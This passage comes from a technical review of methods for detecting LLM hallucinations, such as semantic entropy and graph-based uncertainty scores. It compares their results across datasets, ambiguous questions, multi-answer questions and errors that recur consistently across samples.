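For each question, they compared the uncertainty score with the share of the 20 samples that were right. They set aside 1,000 questions to tune settings such as the eigenvalue cutoff, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different random splits.

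On TriviaQA with LLaMA, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 85.3% for the degree score, 85.0% for the eigenvalue score and 84.7% for eccentricity, all using entailment to measure similarity. Semantic entropy reached 79.2%. Random rejection gave 61.2% and a perfect ordering 87.0%, so the graph-based scores were close to the maximum. Keeping only the half of questions with the lowest degree scores would have raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%.

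The next table compares the degree score with semantic entropy on all the open models. The last two columns give the prediction-rejection ratio, calculated here from the published areas.

| Dataset and model | Random | Perfect | Degree | Semantic entropy | Ratio, degree | Ratio, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA | 61.2 | 87.0 | 85.3 | 79.2 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA 2 | 76.2 | 96.5 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
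| TriviaQA, OPT | 25.8 | 54.7 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| CoQA, LLaMA | 62.5 | 86.3 | 81.5 | 78.8 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| CoQA, LLaMA 2 | 78.7 | 96.9 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| CoQA, OPT | 53.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 | 70.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA | 23.6 | 47.7 | 41.1 | 36.0 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA 2 | 44.1 | 77.6 | 63.4 | 62.4 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Natural Questions, OPT | 8.6 | 23.3 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

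The degree score beat semantic entropy in seven of the nine rows and tied with it in one. Semantic entropy led only on TriviaQA with LLaMA 2, probably because LLaMA 2 ran at a sampling temperature of 0.6 and the other models at 1. When Lin and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.5, semantic entropy led on TriviaQA for all three open models.

The comparison may also be unfair to semantic entropy. Lin and colleagues probably used the 2023 formula, since the 2024 one had not yet appeared. It is unclear from these results how much of the degree score's lead would remain against the newer formula.

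GPT-3.5 returned no token probabilities, so only black-box scores could be computed for it. On TriviaQA, the three graph-based scores reached areas of 95.0% to 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for the number of semantic sets and 87.4% for random rejection.

### Similarity mattered more than the score

The three graph-based scores differed little from one another when they used the same similarity measure. Changing the measure had a larger effect, as the areas for LLaMA on Natural Questions show:

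| Score | Entailment | Contradiction | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 40.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 |
| Eccentricity | 40.4 | 34.3 | 39.8 |
| Degree | 41.1 | 37.3 | 40.2 |

With entailment, the best and worst scores are 0.7 points apart. For eccentricity, switching from entailment to contradiction lowers its performance by 6.1 points. The degree score's sensitivity to how evenly the answers are split seems to have added little on these datasets.

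Entailment was usually the best choice. Lin and colleagues suggest that contradiction does badly when a model produces poor answers that are unrelated to each other. In their question about the plague of Athens, the samples included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle", which the contradiction measure counts as similar because they do not conflict. But for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the eigenvalue score reached 75.5% with contradiction and 75.2% with entailment.

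Graded similarity clearly worked better than counting clusters. On CoQA with LLaMA, the number of semantic sets gave an area of 67.6%, only about five points above random rejection, while the eigenvalue score gave 81.3% with entailment. Most of the improvement probably comes from keeping the intermediate values, because the eigenvalue score still reached 80.9% with contradiction, which tends to treat neutral pairs as similar. The count's lenient merging rule has the same tendency, which could explain part of the gap.

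The degree and eccentricity scores can also rank individual answers. On TriviaQA with LLaMA, using each answer's own degree confidence raised the area from 85.3% to 88.9%. The area for the eigenvalue score stayed at 85.0% because that score gives every answer to a question the same value. With LLaMA 2, the area for the degree score rose only from 93.1% to 93.2%, but even the perfect ordering gained only 0.4 points.

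### From ranking errors to counting confabulations

All three studies measured how well a score ranks right and wrong answers to short, mostly factual questions. Semantic entropy did better than ordinary entropy in both Oxford studies, across several model families and three ways of grading, so that result is fairly secure for this kind of question. The results are weaker evidence of why the answers were wrong.

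Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a principal category of error because semantic entropy, which is suited only to confabulations, outperformed a trained probe, which can learn to detect errors of any kind. This follows only if the probe was good at detecting the other errors. If it did badly because it had only 400 training questions, its lower AUROC is weak evidence about the mix of errors.

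The AUROC of 0.790 cannot settle the matter either, because it averages over every kind of wrong answer. Suppose that a share $f$ of the wrong answers are consistent errors, which the model repeats in nearly every sample, and that they score about the same as right answers. Their AUROC is then 0.5, and if the AUROC for confabulations alone is $A$, the overall figure is

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5f + A(1 - f)$$

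Very different mixtures of errors give the same total:

| Consistent errors, as a share of all errors | AUROC for confabulations alone | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Researchers would have to label the type of each error to tell these cases apart, for example by checking whether the same wrong answer recurs across samples. Even then, the share of each type would apply only to the conditions of the test. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages partly to induce confabulations, so confabulations may be rarer when a model has a document to consult.

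A score can also rank answers well without being a probability of error. Lin and colleagues converted scores into probabilities in a separate step, using 1,000 graded questions to learn how often answers with a given confidence were right. For eccentricity on TriviaQA with LLaMA, the resulting probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by 0.026 on average. A user with a different model or different questions would need new graded examples.

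The researchers chose most of the datasets because their answers are easy to grade. Kuhn and colleagues note that judging summaries would take more human effort, and Lin and colleagues say the same of open-ended conversation. The three studies tested longer answers only in the 2024 paper's experiment on biographies.

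## Experiments with ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers

Most questions in the first experiments had one right answer, so a model that had learned it would tend to repeat it across samples. Many everyday questions have several right answers. If someone asks a model to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, five samples might contain "Royalists" three times and "Parliamentarians" twice. Both answers are right, but discrete semantic entropy is 0.673, the same as for the 3-to-2 split between the two KRAS mutations. A system that rejects answers with high entropy could therefore reject a correct one.

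An ambiguous question can cause the same false alarm. For example, "When did the series The Office end?" has different answers for the British and American series, and a model that can produce both dates may sometimes give one and sometimes the other.

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and more training data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself. In language, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), it often appears when several responses are equally valid or a phrase has more than one meaning. Both kinds make sampled answers vary, but only epistemic uncertainty is a sign of confabulation.

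Unclear questions are hard to place in this division. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) counts them as aleatoric because even a perfect model could not tell which meaning the user intended. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, point out that the user can remove this uncertainty by clarifying the question. They therefore separate three sources of uncertainty that call for different responses. If the model lacks knowledge, it should decline or look the matter up. If the question has several right answers, the model can give one of them, and if the question is unclear, it should ask what the user means.

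### One question in three versions

To compare the three sources, Goloburda and colleagues took 592 questions from *MAQA* (2024), a dataset of questions with several answers, and used GPT-5 to rewrite each one in three versions. For the first version, they picked one valid answer at random, and GPT-5 added details that ruled out the others. The second version asked for any one of the valid answers, as in the Civil War question.

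The third version was the one-answer question with a key detail removed. In an example from the instructions to GPT-5, the original question is about which club first won three named European football tournaments, while the unclear version refers only to "all three of those tournaments".

Graduate students then checked every question. They searched Google to confirm the answers to the one-answer versions, and made sure that nobody could answer the unclear versions without more information. GPT-5 did worst at writing the unclear versions, of which the students accepted 348 unchanged, edited 218 and rejected 26. Goloburda and colleagues dropped a question if any of its versions failed, which left 539 triplets.

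Five models answered the questions: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. All are instruction-tuned, non-reasoning models. GPT-5 graded the answers. For the unclear questions, it counted only a request for clarification or a refusal as correct. A human grader agreed with GPT-5 on at least 98% of a sample of each question type.

Goloburda and colleagues compared 16 uncertainty scores by their prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), rejecting up to 75% of answers. The table gives averages over the five models. The graph-based scores in it use entailment to measure similarity. Their formula for semantic entropy weights each cluster by its share of the samples, which avoids the main fault of the 2023 formula.

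| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Degree | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Eccentricity | 0.553 | 0.415 | 0.397 | 0.380 |
| Number of semantic sets | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
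| Answer's log-probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

### Several right answers raise the score

On questions with several right answers, semantic entropy and the three graph-based scores lost 25–30% of their PRR. Semantic density, the best score on one-answer questions, fell below semantic entropy. Verbalised confidence, where the program shows the model its own answer and asks for the probability that the answer is right, fell furthest.

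Goloburda and colleagues attribute the fall to probability being spread over several valid answers. If a model gives $N$ right answers equally often, each has a probability of $1/N$ and a negative log-probability of $\ln N$. With four such answers, the negative log-probability of each and the semantic entropy are both 1.39. A model that gives two wrong answers equally often has a semantic entropy of only 0.69, so the model that answers correctly appears less reliable. The degree score has the same problem, at 0.75 for the four right answers and 0.50 for the two wrong ones.

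The averages hide large differences between the models:

| Model | Accuracy, one right answer | Accuracy, several | Semantic entropy, one | Semantic entropy, several | Eigenvalue, one | Eigenvalue, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 76.3% | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.680 | 0.614 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 76.6% | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.473 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.433 | 0.489 |
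| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 84.6% | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.786 | 0.305 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.468 | 0.220 |

Most of the average drop comes from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, the two most accurate models. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy worked slightly better on questions with several right answers. This is probably because weaker models have learned fewer of the valid answers, so disagreement among their sampled answers still mostly reflects missing knowledge. If so, these false alarms become more common as models improve.

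The sizes of these drops are uncertain. GPT-4.1 gave only 28 wrong answers to the one-answer questions and 44 to the others, so ranking a few errors differently could change its PRR noticeably. The rewriting also changed the meaning of the questions, which may explain part of the drops.

### Unclear questions lower it

Unclear questions caused the opposite failure. The models usually chose one interpretation and answered it. Llama 3.1 8B asked what the user meant, or refused to answer, for 3.5% of the unclear questions, Qwen did for 0.7%, and the other three models never did. If a model chooses the same interpretation in every sample, the answers agree and the uncertainty score is low. Goloburda and colleagues found that unclear questions had lower scores than clear questions that the models got wrong.

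The scores were still of some use for detecting errors. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, so all 539 of its answers to unclear questions counted as wrong, and they made up 95% of its errors in the mixed test. Semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.389 in that test, so it usually ranked answers to unclear questions above right answers to clear ones. Verbalised confidence had the highest PRR for Qwen and Llama 3.3 70B, about 0.53 for both.

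The prompt probably contributed to the low clarification rates, because it asked for one short sentence and told the models to "Provide only the answer". Goloburda and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt could produce more requests for clarification. The results therefore show how the scores behave when a model answers an unclear question, but not how often a chatbot would answer one in ordinary use.

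### Why samples alone cannot separate the causes

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a mathematical account of the problem. They write $p$ for the model's probabilities over the possible meanings and assume that each question also has a true distribution, $p^*$. If there is one right answer, $p^*$ gives it a probability of 1. For a question that asks for one component of the fire triangle, $p^*$ is divided between heat, fuel and oxygen. The model's expected loss then has two parts:

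$$-\sum_y p^*(y) \ln p(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y) \ln p^*(y)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y) \ln \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution, which even a perfect model cannot reduce. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as this divergence.

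When a question has one right answer $y^*$, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\ln p(y^*)$. High entropy then guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there are two possible meanings and the entropy is at least 0.500. Neither meaning can have probability above 0.8, and one of them is the right answer, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is at most 0.199, one meaning has a probability of at least 0.95. Epistemic uncertainty is then at most 0.05 if that meaning is right, but at least 3.0 if it is wrong. Entropy cannot distinguish the two cases, but a model with low average loss cannot make many such confident errors. If the average loss is 0.2 and the entropy is this low on 80% of questions, the theorem implies that epistemic uncertainty is small on at least 91% of those questions.

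Both guarantees fail when several answers can be right. For any model distribution, the true distribution might be identical, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero. Or the only right answer might be the one the model gives the lowest probability, which makes it at least $\ln K$ for $K$ meanings. For a 3-to-2 split, the epistemic uncertainty would be 0 if both answers were right in those proportions, and $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92, if only the minority answer were right. The samples are the same in both cases, so no score computed from $p$ alone can always distinguish them.

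Tomov and colleagues tested semantic entropy but not the eigenvalue, degree or eccentricity scores. The argument should apply to those scores too, because they use only the sampled answers and comparisons between them. However, the argument shows only that a score can fail, not how often it will.

The argument may not apply to a method that uses information $p$ does not contain. If the user knows that each question has one right answer, the original guarantees apply again. Clarifying a question can help when its wording is unclear, but not when a clear question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues suggest training models to represent their own uncertainty instead of extracting it afterwards.

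Comparing several models is not enough. Suppose three models are asked to name a component of the fire triangle, and each always names the same one, but no two models name the same component. They disagree as much as possible, but the average of their distributions is close to the true distribution.

### How close the scores come to chance

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers to each question by counting how often English Wikipedia states each answer as a fact. For a question about the fire triangle, they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a dataset of questions with more than one interpretation. They evaluated each score by its concordance, the chance that it correctly ranks two questions by epistemic uncertainty.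 Like AUROC, concordance is 0.5 for random guessing.

Across six models, semantic entropy had a concordance of 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer. This fell to 0.57–0.67 on AmbigQA and 0.52–0.59 on MAQA. AmbigQA was easier partly because many of its questions turned out to have almost all their probability on one answer. Results for four sizes of Gemma 3 show how model strength affects the score:

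| Model | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

As model size increased, semantic entropy performed better on TriviaQA but fell almost to chance on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues think the smallest models often gave arbitrary answers on MAQA because they did not know any right ones, so high entropy still indicated ignorance. This explanation is consistent with the differences between models that Goloburda and colleagues found.

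The near-chance results also depend on what Tomov and colleagues used the scores to predict. A model that always answers "oxygen" to the fire-triangle question is always right for a user who wants one correct component, but its distribution differs from the Wikipedia counts. With their minimum probability of 0.01 for answers that never appear in the samples, its epistemic uncertainty is about 2.2, as high as that of a model that gives the only right answer to a trivia question a probability of 0.11.

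Goloburda and colleagues counted any valid answer as correct, which is closer to what such a user needs. By that standard, the scores became less useful but stayed clearly better than chance on average.

### Asking the model about clarified questions

One remedy is to find out whether the question is unclear before interpreting any disagreement. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) does this by generating several clarified versions of the question and collecting the model's answers to each. The method divides the entropy of the pooled answers $Y$ into two parts, where $c$ is one clarification:

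$$H(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_c[H(Y \mid x, c)]}_{\text{from the unclear question}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c[H(Y \mid x, c)]}_{\text{left after clarification}}$$

Suppose the clarified versions ask about the British and the American *Office*. If the model always gives one date for the British series and another for the American one, the pooled entropy is 0.69 and the entropy after clarification is zero, so all the disagreement came from the unclear question. If the model instead splits its answers evenly between the same two dates for each series, the entropy is 0.69 both pooled and after clarification, which suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

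Clarified versions of a question can also help a system choose an answer, though the benefit seems limited. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), ambiguity and missing context reduced accuracy, and averaging the answers over five possible clarifications recovered only some of the loss.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that detecting an unclear question does not require answers. Their method applies semantic entropy to readings of the question by generating clarifications, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups. One version also uses an LLM to estimate how plausible each reading is, since, for example, a question about the ten-dollar bill more often refers to American money than to Canadian.

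Answers are left out because they also depend on what the model knows. A model that knows only one of two versions of a series may give the same date for both, which hides the ambiguity. Nahum and colleagues tested this by keeping the clarifications fixed and changing the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, using smaller models lowered the AUROC for detecting ambiguity by up to 0.042.

They then compared the methods on a set of questions about images, a set of requests to turn into database queries, and AmbigQA. Averaged over the three datasets, the version with plausibility estimates had an AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for clarification ensembling. On AmbigQA alone, the two were almost equal, at 0.670 and 0.667, but the new method used 157 output tokens per question, compared with 645 for clarification ensembling.

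Nahum and colleagues also used the scores to decide when to ask the user for clarification on AmbigQA. Using their entropy over readings led to slightly more accurate final answers than using the other uncertainty scores. An AUROC of 0.63 is still low for this purpose, because a system relying on such a score would often ask about clear questions or fail to ask about unclear ones.

### Rephrasing and the eigenvalue score

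Another approach is to reword the question without clarifying it and see whether the answers change. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, warn against using an LLM for the rewording, because its version may keep only one reading and remove the ambiguity before anyone measures it. They instead use fixed rules that replace words with dictionary synonyms, expand "Who's" to "Who is", change "When" to "At what time", or add an opening such as "Hey so".

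The program pools five answers to the original question with one answer to each reworded version, then computes the eigenvalue score for the whole set. A high score now serves as a sign of an unclear question. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also computed the eigenvalue score from ten answers to the original wording. The AUROCs for telling ambiguous from unambiguous text questions were:

| Questions and wording | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
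|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations based on CoQA, original only | 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.532 |
| Conversations based on CoQA, with rewording | 0.615 | 0.634 | 0.650 |
| AmbigQA with a passage, original only | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.558 |
| AmbigQA with a passage, with rewording | 0.630 | 0.501 | 0.516 |

Without rewording, the eigenvalue score and semantic entropy were both little better than chance. This fits the finding that models often answer only one interpretation of an unclear question. The low sampling temperature of 0.5 may also have reduced the variation. Rewording helped with all three models on the conversations, but with only one on AmbigQA. The conversation set has just 200 questions, so each AUROC on it has a standard error of about 0.04.

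The improvement was more consistent for questions about objects in photographs, where rewording raised the AUROC from 0.63–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. Some of the change could come from the number of answers, which depends on how many rules apply to a question. A larger set of answers can contain more different meanings.

An ambiguity signal can also supplement an uncertainty score. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines the two in a trained error predictor and reports that adding the ambiguity signal improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty score tested. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.904 on TriviaQA. Training the predictor requires questions with ambiguity labels, which may not exist for many subjects.

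## Errors that recur in every sample

Questions with several right answers can make a reliable model look uncertain. The opposite mistake occurs when the samples agree on a wrong answer. Suppose two models are asked for the target of sotorasib. One correctly answers KRAS G12C in all ten samples, and the other answers KRAS G12D in all ten. With a perfect entailment model, both have a discrete semantic entropy, degree score and eccentricity of 0, and an eigenvalue score of 1.

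Each of these scores depends only on the model's distribution over answers and on how similar the answers are. Two questions with matching distributions therefore get the same score, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other. Drawing more samples does not help, because it only improves the estimate of the same distribution.

Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations as arbitrary, which excludes errors that recur in every sample from their claim. In the University of Oxford press release *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, which describes their paper, Farquhar says, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He adds that the most dangerous failures of AI are confident and systematic.

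Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly detectors do on consistent errors. For each wrong answer a model gave, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They then tested how well several methods separated each kind of error, self-consistent or not, from right answers. The table gives the average AUROC over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions).

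| Method | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the worst at detecting consistent errors and the best at detecting other errors. An average AUROC below 0.5 means that consistent errors tended to get lower uncertainty scores than right answers. This can happen because some right answers vary between samples. For example, if every consistent error and 90% of right answers score 0, the AUROC is 0.45, since ties count as half.

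With these averages, semantic entropy's overall AUROC would be about 0.80 if a fifth of a model's errors were consistent and 0.67 if half were.

### How often all the samples agree on a wrong answer

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest estimates. The researchers, at the bank BNY, tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, normally with ten samples per question at temperature 1. Among the questions that produced a hallucination, the share whose samples all fell into one semantic cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial summaries. Samples on AmbigQA can also differ because its questions are ambiguous.

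The 99% probably overstates how often the model repeated the same error. Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) rather than with an entailment model. Two summaries of the same passage can have very similar embeddings and still disagree on a figure. The researchers had also filled the passages with similar company names and nearby numbers to provoke such mistakes.

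The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the clustering hid real differences. On the financial summaries, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, while von Neumann entropy computed from the same similarities without clustering reached 0.750. But with GPT-4.1-mini, von Neumann entropy reached only 0.468, so graded similarity does not reliably solve the problem.

Clustered semantic entropy also did poorly on the other datasets. For GPT-5.4, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62 on all seven. The datasets are small, with at most 200 questions and only 30 in one, but together the results give little support for using this version of the method on recent models.

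In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted errors by their apparent cause. They first used a separate set of questions to check whether the model knew the relevant fact. They classed the error as wrong knowledge if the model clearly favoured a false alternative, and as a knowledge deficit if it had no clear preference. If the model knew the fact, they asked the original question six more times. Two to four wrong answers counted as unstable inference, and five or six counted as context distraction, meaning that something in the question misled the model.

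On TriviaQA, wrong knowledge accounted for 47.6% of errors, knowledge deficits for 37.4%, context distraction for 11.2% and unstable inference for 2.4%. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, context distraction was the largest group at 47.1%, and unstable inference made up 20.0%.

These figures suggest that many errors have a lasting cause, but they do not measure how many errors recur in every sample. Tong and colleagues assigned the two knowledge labels without checking whether the original answer recurred, and six wrong samples can contain six different answers. The labels also do not explain why semantic entropy works better on one dataset than the other. Knowledge deficits and unstable inference, the two types that should make samples vary, together account for about 40% of errors on each dataset. Yet for Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.503 on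 GSM8K.

### The effects of model size and training

Consistent errors seem to make up a growing share of errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted consistent errors and errors that varied between samples in five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four sizes of Llama, from 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more. A larger model therefore gives fewer wrong answers, but sampling is less likely to reveal those that remain.

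Their low sampling temperature tends to raise the number of consistent errors by making agreement more likely, while requiring all the answers to match lowers it. The trend is more informative than the exact number because they used the same settings for every model, but none of the models dates from after 2024.

Training a model to follow instructions can also reduce the variety of its answers. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had only the first stage of training, with the instruction-tuned version on questions from TruthfulQA. All ten samples formed a single cluster for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruction-tuned model.

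Liu tested successive versions of another model, Zephyr, to find which training stage was responsible. The share was 0.0% for the base model and 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It rose to 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour answers that raters preferred. Liu concludes that DPO causes most of the loss of variety. The percentages are consistent with a test of 200 questions, in which case DPO would have raised the count from three to eight.

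The size of the effect varied widely between models. Tulu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, went through both DPO and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but only 0.5% of its questions produced a single cluster, compared with 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. The large change in Qwen3-14B may therefore come from its particular training recipe. Tulu 3 is also the only direct test of reinforcement learning in this comparison, and its result is no evidence that this stage must narrow the answers. However, Liu cites earlier work in which such training reduced the variety of final answers while increasing uncertainty over individual tokens.

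These rates depend on a clustering rule that compares pairs of adjacent words. A base model tends to vary its wording more than a tuned one, so part of the difference could reflect style rather than meaning. The choice of rule greatly affects the rates. In the main test, 40% of the 790 questions produced a single cluster when the rule compared word pairs, and 79% did when it compared embeddings.

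Raising the temperature restored only some of the variety. The share of cases in which all samples formed a single cluster fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. Pawar and colleagues saw a similar pattern on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. There, the share fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose.

More agreement among samples harms error detection only if the samples also agree more on wrong answers. This is likely on TruthfulQA, because its questions target popular misconceptions. Liu computed semantic entropy with entailment models on 200 of these questions and got an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.51, which is close to chance. However, the LLM grader agreed only moderately with TruthfulQA's reference answers, which would pull any score towards chance.

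### Errors that follow from an earlier error

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others, which researchers call snowballing. A model that has written the wrong birthplace for someone may then name a school in that town, which fits the text so far. If new samples continue from the same text, they all contain the first mistake and may agree on the next one.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested semantic entropy on runs of consecutive false claims in long answers from four sizes of Qwen3. An LLM with web search checked each claim. The table compares the first false claim in a run with those that followed.

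| Model | Entropy, first false claim | Entropy, following ones | Number of first | Number of following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on follow-on errors than on first errors, and follow-on errors were nearly four times as common overall. The smallest model accounted for much of that total. It made six follow-on errors for each first error, while the 8-billion-parameter model made about two.

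The larger models made fewer false claims, but each false claim raised the risk of another by more than it did in the smaller models. For the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely.

Chakrabarti explains the drop in entropy by comparing the model with a stronger one, called the oracle. For each possible next token, let $\delta$ be the log-probability under the model, $p_M$, minus the log-probability under the oracle, $p_O$. Averaged over the model's distribution, the squared difference splits into two parts:

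$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \text{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2 + \text{Var}[\delta]$$

The first part is the square of the average disagreement, and the second measures how much the disagreement varies between tokens. After a false claim began, the model's own entropy fell by half within one token, but both forms of disagreement took three to five tokens to fall that far. The model's next-word predictions soon become confident while they still differ from those of a better-informed model.

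Neither part can be computed from $p_M$ alone, so Chakrabarti calls detectors that use only the model's distribution blind to this risk. That is too strong as a general conclusion, because a score can correlate with a quantity it does not contain. The experiment also compares false claims only with other false claims. It shows that follow-on errors are harder to flag at a fixed threshold, but without the entropy of true claims, we cannot compute an AUROC for either kind of error.

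### Token probabilities

The samples only approximate the model's distribution. If a rival answer has a probability of 0.2, ten independent samples will miss it about 11% of the time. The token probabilities of the sampled answers can sometimes show that the model was close to writing something else.

Pawar and colleagues used a score called TopK, which adds the average entropy over the most likely tokens at each position to a measure of how much the model's confidence varies between the ten answers. Among questions with a single cluster, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for right answers on six of the seven datasets.

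TopK still missed many errors. Depending on the dataset, 21–56% of single-cluster hallucinations had a lower TopK score than the median correct answer. An uninformative score would give about 50%, so TopK did not help at the upper end of that range.

Token probabilities worked best when the error was in a precise detail. In one case, the model answered 15 December 2021 when the correct date was 15 December 2022. On the finance and law questions that include this example, TopK had an AUROC of 0.747 with GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.508 for semantic entropy. On SQuAD, both scored about 0.45.

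Token-level uncertainty also helped little in the other tests. Liu found an AUROC of 0.603 for token entropy on the TruthfulQA questions whose sampled answers formed a single cluster, and token probability averaged 0.56 on the consistent errors studied by Tan and colleagues. Token probabilities come from the same distribution as the samples, so they can't expose a wrong answer when the model assigns high probability to every token in it.

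### Rephrased and perturbed questions

Changing the question gives the program a new distribution to compare with the old one. Tong and colleagues give the example of asking a model which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart. The model picks Clapton, possibly because it links the record label more strongly with him.

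The method looks for misleading associations of this kind. It removes each keyword in turn by replacing the model's internal representation of the word with an average one, and measures how far the model's preference between the two candidates shifts. It then deletes an influential keyword and repeats the test on the rest. Deleting a misleading keyword often makes the model switch to the right answer, while deleting the useful clue usually just makes it unsure. A classifier trained on graded answers uses these changes to compute an error score.

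The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Dataset | Keyword perturbation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts the model knows | 0.910 | 0.518 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.794 | 0.528 |
| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.708 |
| DROP | 0.919 | 0.752 |
| GSM8K | 0.747 | 0.503 |

In ScientistQA, the model must choose which of two scientists fits a description, while DROP tests reading comprehension. On ScientistQA, the method did better when the model had learned the facts, as expected if it detects misleading keywords. But its AUROC was highest on TriviaQA, where context distraction accounted for only about a tenth of errors, so it may detect other kinds of error too. The method did worst on GSM8K, where an error can arise at any step of a calculation and need not depend on one word. SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares sampled answers, did better there, with an AUROC of 0.790.

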